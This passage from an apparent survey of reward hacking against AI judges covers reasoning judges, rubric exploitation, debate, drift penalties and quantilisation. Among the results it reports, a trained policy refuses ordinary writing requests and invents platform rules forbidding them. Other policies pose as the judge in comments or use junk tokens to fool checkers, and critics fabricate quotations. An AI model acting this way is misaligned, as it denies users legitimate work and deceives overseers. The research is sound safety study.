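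These studies suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more than the gap, at least for policies that find errors by trial. They give much less reason to expect a moderately better judge to be safe, since the strongest judge in Wang's experiment still accepted about half of the policies' wrong answers late in training.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also improve by thinking for longer. Liu and colleagues compared judges that return a score at once with judges that first write out their reasoning. They trained these judges, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, on scores from a much larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and later used its scores to check the policies.

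Most policies trained with judges without reasoning eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but policies exploited even the largest.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone who trusted the reference judge would have concluded that better judges had solved the problem.

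The researchers then read roughly 100 outputs from one of the most successful policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It had learned to refuse the request, make up a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal, and it did so in every output they read. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules did not allow it to write essays.

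The strategy also worked on models that were not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. The other two policies they trained did worse on the benchmark.

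This result is a problem for both hypotheses. The training judge had 4 billion parameters and the policy 8 billion, yet the outputs also deceived a reference judge with about 120 billion. If a policy can fool a much more capable model without training against it, neither a large capability lead nor high accuracy is enough to protect a judge. The result also weakens every experiment that uses a stronger model in place of true value, because a rising reference score may mean the policy has learned to fool both judges.

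Reasoning by the judge made exploitation harder at first. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens (short pieces of text) before scoring led to more severe hacking than those that wrote about 200. The reference judge scored policies highest when the training judge wrote nearly 1,000 tokens, although that setting produced the deceptive refusals.

For a narrower task, reasoning may be a weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested checkers, which are models that compare a mathematical answer with a known correct one. Nonsense such as empty characters or garbled text easily fooled the checkers that wrote out their reasoning. Checkers that returned a verdict directly were much more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed no reward hacking. Checking whether two answers match takes little thought, so lengthy reasoning may mostly give the policy more text to influence.

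### Better judges with incomplete rubrics

A more capable judge applies a rubric more accurately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts. The panel unanimously rejected 15 to 21% of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly credited in medicine, and 19 to 28% in science. Neither share rose during training, whereas both rose steeply with GPT-4o-mini.

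The weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or covered a related topic instead of the exact point.

The stronger judge also improved the policy on an outside test of medical conversations. With the weaker judge, the policy's score on that test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain.

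However, the rubric itself can be wrong about what makes a good answer. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, the panel compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

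The researchers suspect the cause is what rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer about chest pain is much easier than listing every way the answer could mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded most of this behaviour.

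Yang and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without changing the judge. At each training step they removed a random 30 or 50% of the criteria, using the same reduced rubric for all answers to a given prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward on steps that omit that criterion. On science questions, removing half the criteria raised the reference judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy late in training from 50.4 to 57.4%. The score still fell about 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. On medical questions the gain was 2 points.

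A capable judge can also apply a rubric well and still have one exploitable bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge had 27 billion parameters and the policy had 4 billion. Training with this judge raised the policy's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but when the researchers added a bonus for self-praise, training lowered the score to 36.1 instead. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the experiment can't show how often capable judges have such biases, but it does show that this judge's competence in other respects and much larger size didn't stop the policy from exploiting one.

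None of these rubric studies trained a policy against judges as capable as the ones on the panel, partly because of cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues could afford to use it only for occasional checks, not to score every answer.

### Why a good test score doesn't make a judge robust

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples depends on how common each kind of answer is, and training a model against the judge changes that mix. Suppose a judge always accepts confident solutions with an arithmetic error in the last step, and rejects every other wrong answer. If such solutions make up 1% of the wrong answers in the test set, the judge's false-positive rate is 1%. If training raises their share to 60%, the rate rises to 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

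Liu and colleagues' results show that a fixed test can reveal little about how easily a judge can be exploited. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge before any policy was trained against the judge being tested, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. Some of the reasoning judges had also been trained on the reference judge's written reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's score for the trained policies |
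|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell after a peak |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without it | 86.0 | fell after a peak |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | kept rising, through deceptive refusals |

The first two judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, as did the last two, but the judges in each pair had very different effects in training. A developer could not have predicted the deceptive refusals from the agreement figures, since the test examples presumably contained few answers like them.

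Test scores can also mislead before any policy trains against the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it matched human ratings exactly on 80% of a set of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9%. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, in which the developers were selecting among versions of a judge instead of plans.

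Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. In Wang's experiment, initial accuracy correctly predicted how three new judges would rank in resisting exploitation, although a random guess would be right one time in six. But two of those judges, from Llama and OLMo, had nearly equal accuracy (0.842 and 0.829) and covered 67% and 85% of the distance respectively. A test can help a developer choose between judges, but it doesn't show that even the best of them is safe to optimise against. Tests aimed at patterns the policy already produces are more useful, as Lyu and colleagues found with their exposure measure.

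Changes during training can reveal exploitation that a fixed test misses. In the study with the added biases, an AI agent that didn't know what the bias was compared early and late outputs and found roughly when exploitation had begun in all six affected runs. Simpler monitors that looked at each training step separately missed three of the six.

Developers can also test a judge by training a policy against it on problems whose answers they know but keep hidden. The trial must be long enough, though. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 500-step trial with a reasoning judge would have ended before the reference judge's score rose sharply. The result would also apply only to policies that search much as the trial policy does, and a more capable policy might find an error that the trial policy missed.

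## Giving the judge AI help: debate and other forms of scalable oversight

When a judge isn't accurate enough to optimise against, developers can give it help. In the bridge example, a second AI could point out that summary D leaves out the cracked bearing, and the judge would then only have to look for the bearing in the inspection report. Researchers call methods like this scalable oversight because they hope the methods will keep working when AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

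### Who gives the final verdict

In Constitutional AI and other forms of RLAIF, a language model replaces the human labeller and gives the final verdict. The method itself does not stop the policy from exploiting that model's errors.

Other methods keep the labeller and add AI help. The simplest is a critique, in which a model lists flaws in an output and the labeller reads the list before scoring. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and model-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. The labeller still decides the score, and the policy can still exploit any error that the critic misses.

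Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea in stages. Developers first train assistants on checking tasks that people can judge unaided, then use those assistants to help people judge harder work. For an AI that designs bridges, one assistant might check the load calculations and another might search old inspection reports for similar failures. A person still makes the final judgement, but a mistake that an early assistant learns can affect every system later trained with its help.

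In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, the AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it to help with harder questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that the basic version uses supervised learning, so the AI learns to imitate the combined answers and has no score that it could raise by persuading the person. A wrong answer to one of the smaller questions can still mislead the person.

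Weak-to-strong generalisation gives the labeller no help. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it learns the intended task instead of copying the weaker model's errors. Wentworth's plan for training on human ratings depended on a similar hope. This hope is more reasonable when the errors are random than when they are systematic. Irving and colleagues note that a model that learns by imitation can improve on its training data only by removing unsystematic errors. Yue and Vance's models extended their judges' systematic errors to new questions.

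In debate, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and each gains when the judge sides with it.

| Method | Who gives the final verdict | What limits exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI and other RLAIF | a language model | only that model's accuracy |
| Critiques | a person or judge model that has read the critique | the flaws the critic finds and can explain |
| Recursive reward modelling | a person with trained AI assistants | the assistants' checks |
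| Iterated amplification | a person who combines the AI's answers to smaller questions | imitation, which gives the AI no score to raise |
| Debate | a person or judge model that has read both sides | an opponent that gains by exposing errors |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | the weak labeller | the strong model's tendency to ignore random errors |

### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

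The methods that help a labeller all assume that people can judge work they couldn't have produced. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) takes this idea from complexity theory, where verifying a solution is easier than finding one. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two.

Irving and colleagues describe three kinds of task. People can do the first kind themselves. They can't do the second kind, such as a robot's backflip, but they can judge the results. The results of the third kind may contain flaws too subtle for people to notice, so they need something to point the flaws out. Those criticisms may be mistaken, so people may also need something to point out errors in them.

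Turner and Baker, who wrote the parable of the boy and his mother's evaluations, reject the assumption for the kind of AI they were criticising. They argue that evaluating plans is no easier than generating them if the generator uses knowledge of how the evaluator works to design plans that fool it. They suspected that even a planner of human ability, optimising only for its rating, could fool a judge of human ability, and they saw no reason for the judge to do better as both became more capable.

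A sudoku doesn't answer this objection, because a wrong solution can't pass a check against the rules. Experiments with less exact judges give the objection some support. In Zhou's experiments, for example, judges rejected many more wrong answers if they had first committed to an answer of their own. Kenton and colleagues describe another difficulty for their judge, which has to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. An answer reached through a faulty step might still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure.

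The two positions are partly about different situations. Checking work is usually easier than doing it when whoever produced the work was trying to do the task. Turner and Baker were describing work by something trying only to get a high rating, and a policy trained hard against a judge may start to produce such work.

Debate adds an opponent as capable as the author and rewards it for exposing the author's tricks. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw when the opponent points it out. This makes the gap in ability between author and judge less important, but the judge still has the same weaknesses, and the opponent can exploit them too.

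### How the debate game works

The original version, by Irving and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Two AIs, usually copies of one model, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes each AI better at winning.

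In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side thinks nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or hear every argument, because each debater picks the point most likely to defeat the other.

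The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an AI trained to win does best by telling the truth. After training, developers can stop at the second step and use the answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how far such a game could extend a judge's reach. Let H be a judge that can check a statement in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the length of the statement. A judge that examines one proposed answer x to a question q can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true". If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes

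∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means Alice has some answer x that survives every reply y Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With a polynomial number of turns, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice has to say how many primes there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and that she is right about whether the last number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

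The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the first assumption. One debater's expected payoff is p, the chance that the verifier accepts its claim, and the other's is 1 − p. For problems with a suitable set of rules, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even if its computing time is limited.

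Later theoretical work proposed prover–estimator debate, a variant designed to handle obfuscated arguments, which persuade the judge but are hard to check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this variant on questions about long texts. They set the rewards to match the theory, but its assumptions did not hold for real models of limited capacity.

In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues used a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The lying debater had to name its false digit in advance. It did much better without that rule, because it could change its answer to fit the pixels already shown.

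### Training a policy with a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source, unless developers add something to the training process. They tested debate as a possible addition.

Their game has an author and a critic. The author writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic reads it and writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the author's final answer is correct. If r is the share of votes for the author, the rewards are

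author's reward = r  
critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes favour the author, the author gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model plays both parts with different instructions, and training improves both at once. Each can reason before writing, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

A useful critic reduces what an optimiser can gain by tricking the judge. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge accepted claims of special authority 61% of the time, which gave that trick an exposure of 3.33. If a critique cut the acceptance rate to 10%, the exposure would fall to about 0.55, far below the level at which any pattern became established in their main runs.

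The policy was a model in roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues kept unchanged. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on rewards for correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit. The table shows accuracy on problems held out from training.

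| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct-answer rewards. The gain is small, at two percentage points, and is based on three runs with the judge alone and four with debate. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

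The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, so developers don't have to stop training exactly when accuracy peaks. Without an answer key, they can't tell when that happens.

The judge's reliability also fell steadily when it worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that accepted every solution would be right 75% of the time if the policy solved 75% of the problems.

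Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't learn to insert these comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

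Part of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the author on only half of each batch, so each step put less pressure on the author to find the judge's errors. But slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than the plain judge. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy exploited it faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly.

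Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. The policy learned the judge's weaknesses faster, and what it learned carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest one trick may work on many problems, while mathematical skills tend to be more specific. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could have an outsized effect.

### A weaker judge, and critics that fool it

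To test whether debate can make up for a poor judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the author answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra turn, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and one critique. In early tests with the normal judge, the extra turn had made no difference, presumably because one critique was already enough.

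The debates were often poor. The critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations, falsely claimed that the author had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. The author's replies became equally heated. Accuracy held up anyway, so a game can train a good author even if much of the arguing is dishonest.

Kenton and colleagues designed their method to tolerate some dishonesty. They keep only the author's first answer after training, and compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In the original proposal, by contrast, both AIs choose what to argue for and may agree. A critic that earns 1 − r also gains when it persuades the judge to reject a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues instructed one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did.

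The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it was winning on almost every problem, and the author's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, though a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

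In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems than Kenton and colleagues used. The debaters had 30 billion parameters and the weaker of the two judges had 8 billion. Critics learned to condemn every solution in strong language, right or wrong. In one version, where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, it learned to say first that the solution looked correct and then to denounce it. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge was right much less often, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions.

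The authors' accuracy still rose. With the weaker judge, their final accuracy was between what they reached without a critic and what they reached with correct-answer rewards. Accuracy can rise despite harsh language because lowering the scores of all solutions to a problem by about the same amount leaves the correct ones ahead. But if the judge comes to reject everything, the author will learn nothing. Each of these results comes from a single run.

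Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues partly to the policy Wells and colleagues started with. It could already solve most of the easier problems, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning. Critique length may also matter. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) a turn, and Kenton and colleagues' critic had also won by fooling the judge when the length of its critiques wasn't capped. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

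### What makes a critic useful

The critic may not have to improve along with the author. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026, selecting among many samples to approximate training with less compute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers could then select more strongly for solutions the judge rated highly, for critiques that lowered those ratings, or for both.

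On programming and formal-proof questions, selecting the judge's highest-rated solutions lowered accuracy. An ordinary critique reduced this drop, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference. The study used only 28 questions, and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues instead found that a ready-made critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that over a long training run, the model writing the answers can learn to make errors that a fixed critic misses. Choosing the best of 20 answers would show little of this effect, because it doesn't train the model.

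Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique helps a judge label answers correctly. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any of the models. A critic helped in three pairs, mostly by reducing the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers, which fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further exchanges added nothing measurable.

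In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges in those pairs also checked answers much less when a critic was present, because they treated its opinion as evidence to summarise. Developers can test for both problems before training. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern helps explain why results on debate have been mixed, including Engels and colleagues' success rate of barely 50%.

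Debate may help human judges more than it helps model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known technologies, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but didn't improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements.

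Model judges started with more knowledge and had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The human judges' accuracy of 57.6% is encouraging mainly by comparison, since it is not far above guessing between two options.

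### Judging good outcomes without an answer key

A dispute about mathematics can narrow to a single step that the judge can check. Disputes about whether an outcome is good only partly work this way. Suppose an AI proposes the crowded chicken sheds and reports that the birds are healthy. A critic could answer that many of them can't walk, and the judge could check this in a vet's records. But if the first AI then argues that cheaper food matters more than the birds' suffering, there may be no fact that settles the argument, in which case the verdict depends on what the judge values.

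Debate therefore seems more likely to correct false or incomplete reports than mistaken values. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their results, that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks and less when it has to change the judge's existing belief. In one experiment, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a topic. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while copies instructed to hold the true belief improved slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also instructed to hold a false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the effect depends on the judge. A model instructed to hold a belief may also behave differently from one that acquired it in training.

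Irving and colleagues raised this doubt in 2018. They wrote that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it would move people away from moral views that were wrong from the start. They proposed testing debate on questions where people have known biases, to see whether longer debates strengthen or weaken the bias.

Moral questions also tend to involve many considerations at once, while a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise how the considerations balance and let the other attack any part of it. This works if each consideration can be weighed separately and the results added together. It is less clear that it would work for the sheds, where the importance of cheap food might depend on how poor the buyers are and what else they could eat.

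Debate may not be able to establish an answer to some questions. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can defend the admission. The game would be useless if debaters could win every time by saying that nobody can know. But a judge that never accepted such an admission would push debaters towards false confidence, which is a serious fault in a source of moral advice.

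Even a purely factual debate needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if nobody may look at it. The diamond in the vault raises the same problem. A critic might know that somebody has altered the camera, but the judge sees only normal footage and has no reason to believe the critic over the author. The critic needs other evidence to show the judge, such as a second sensor's readings or a record that the author couldn't edit.

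Without an answer key, developers also can't easily tell whether debate is working. Kenton and colleagues could see the judge's reliability fall only because they had the correct answers. For tasks without such answers, they suggest using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. That judge could be fooled too, since Liu and colleagues' policy, which made up rules to justify its refusals, fooled a judge far larger than the one it had trained against.

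Kenton and colleagues expect people to shift from judging individual outputs to writing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. They also warn that debate works only if both AIs are trying to win. If the AIs are already misaligned when training begins, they might cooperate to fool the judge.

For a planner, adding a critic changes what the search looks for. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for plan a after critique c, and the critic always finds the most damaging critique, the planner chooses the plan with the highest value of

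min over c of J(a, c)

The planner can now exploit only the errors the judge still makes after hearing the strongest case against a plan. This rules out tricks a critic can expose, such as a false claim to have checked the figures. It may also rule out good plans that are easy to attack, so the planner will favour plans that are easy to defend. If the judge sees nothing wrong with birds that can't walk, a critic gains nothing by mentioning them, and the planner can still choose the sheds.

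## Limiting optimisation, and agents that do not aim at the score

Better judges and useful critics leave fewer errors to exploit, but some will remain. Developers can limit how hard an AI optimises the judge's score, so that it reaches fewer of those errors. They can also try to build an agent that doesn't aim for a high score, so that it has no reason to look for errors.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

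The usual limit in training is a penalty on the KL divergence, the measure of drift in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Instead of maximising the judge's score J alone, training maximises

average J − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the current policy writes. An output that the policy now writes far more often than it did at the start therefore adds a lot to the penalty.

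The policy with the highest total multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(J/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. In an invented example, 89.9% of a model's answers are ordinary, 10% are good and 0.1% contain a trick that fools the judge. The judge scores them 5, 7 and 9, while their true values are 5, 7 and 1.

| Penalty β | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Tricks | Average true value |
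|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 76.3% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

A heavy penalty keeps the trick rare but also prevents most of the improvement, while a light one lets the trick become dominant. The best penalty depends on how common and harmful the tricks are, which developers usually don't know.

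The penalty can reduce performance even when the reward is hard to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using fixed rules to check its answers and their format. It solved 52.1% of the test problems when trained without a penalty and 44.2% when trained with one. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

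The penalty for moving away from the starting policy suits reward models, because they are most accurate on outputs similar to those they were trained on. A prompted language-model judge is not especially accurate on the starting policy's outputs, so the penalty helps mainly because that policy rarely produces outputs that trick the judge.

### Avoiding steep peaks in the score

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different limit, gradient regularisation. They argue that many tricks rely on narrow peaks in the score. For example, odd formatting may lead a judge to give full marks when a slightly different format would not. A good answer tends to keep its score when its wording changes a little.

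The gradient measures how steeply the average score changes as training adjusts the policy's weights. Gradient regularisation penalises steepness, so training maximises

average J − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy may move far from its starting point as long as it avoids regions where the score changes sharply.

The experiment testing this used a language-model judge with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge received each problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, and rated the solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' accuracy on test problems.

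| Training | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no limit | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules, no limit | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a limit, training against the judge left the larger policy able to solve almost no problems. In the smaller policy's runs, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early. The smaller policy had learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which fooled the judge even though the judge was given the correct answer.

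Gradient regularisation did better than the drift penalty with both policies. The results for the smaller policy average three runs, but those for the larger one come from single runs. The method also added little time to training in a related experiment, where it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds. The gradient grew as hacking began, so developers might be able to use this growth as a warning.

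But an error can also cover a broad region of outputs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might then favour that region and even cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this. In Wang's experiments on judge hacking, most of the accepted errors examined were in fluent solutions. This gives some reason for concern, because a judge that accepts such a solution will probably accept a slightly reworded version too.

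Another of their results suggests that distance from the starting model is not the main problem. They kept the drift penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy, which let the policy move further in stages. On a summarisation task, one model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference point to 78.1% with resets. Lowering β did not produce the same improvement. However, the resets required many more training steps, and the win rates were based on a larger reward model's scores.

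### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the judge's score and the true value diverge. This saves computing time, but they need some measure of true value to know when to stop. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and used its verdicts on the policy to choose the stopping point. They could do this because GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences were the target.

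Developers have no cheap and reliable authority on whether an outcome is good. If they had one, they would use it as the judge. But they may be able to afford occasional checks by an authority that is too expensive to score every output, such as a panel of experts who read 100 outputs after every 100 steps. This would limit the damage from errors that the experts can recognise. Using a stronger model in place of the experts is riskier, because the policy may learn to fool both judges, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

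There may also be no single best time to stop training. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions and fell from 15.2 to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but on a task without an answer key, developers would see only the rising reward.

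### Choosing at random among the better plans

Quantilisation limits a planner instead of a training run. The planner draws plans from a source that people consider reasonably safe, such as a model that imitates competent professionals. It keeps the highest-scoring fraction q and picks one of those at random. For any plan,

chance of choosing it ≤ its share of the source / q

Suppose that one in 10,000 plans from the source would be disastrous and that the judge gives all of these the top score. A planner that compares 10,000 plans and takes the highest-scoring one has about a 63% chance of disaster. If it picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% of the source, the chance is 1%.

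Quantilisation with q at 1% can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source. This is a firmer guarantee than a drift penalty gives, because the penalty limits an average over all outputs and can still let one kind of output become much more common. In the table of penalties, setting β to 0.5 made the trick about 319 times as common.

The same limit applies to excellent plans. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans had an expected true value of 2.72, while a random choice from the top 1% would average about 1.88. If only one plan in a million would solve a hard problem, the planner has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. Quantilisation therefore suits tasks for which an ordinary good plan is enough.

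The guarantee also depends on the source. A policy trained on the judge's scores would be a poor source because it may produce tricks often. Small risks add up over repeated choices. If each choice has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent choices is about 63%.

### Valuing hard work instead of a high rating

Under all of these limits, the AI still optimises the score, only less strongly. Alex Turner argued in a later essay (2022) that designers should not make an agent aim for high evaluations at all. In the parable he wrote with Baker, the boy who cares about his mother's evaluations looks for weaknesses in her judgement. Turner's essay describes in more detail how the other boy, who values hard work itself, might think.

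The boy arrives at school and finds his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in maths class and learn less. He cares about learning, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He chose this plan because he expected it to help him work, without searching for the plan he would rate highest.

The agent Turner has in mind can still evaluate its plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is not aiming at the score. He would be aiming at it if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate highest for fun.

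Turner denied that caring about evaluations is nearly the same as caring about the thing evaluated. He imagined two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. If they became superintelligent, both would make diamonds. An AI that cares only about how an evaluator rates plans for making diamonds would instead find a plan that fools the evaluator.

Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train an evaluator able to withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were moderately smarter. He allowed for some exceptions, such as an evaluator that approves only a few plans written out in advance. Nobody can fool that evaluator, but it can't help find plans that people couldn't have written themselves.

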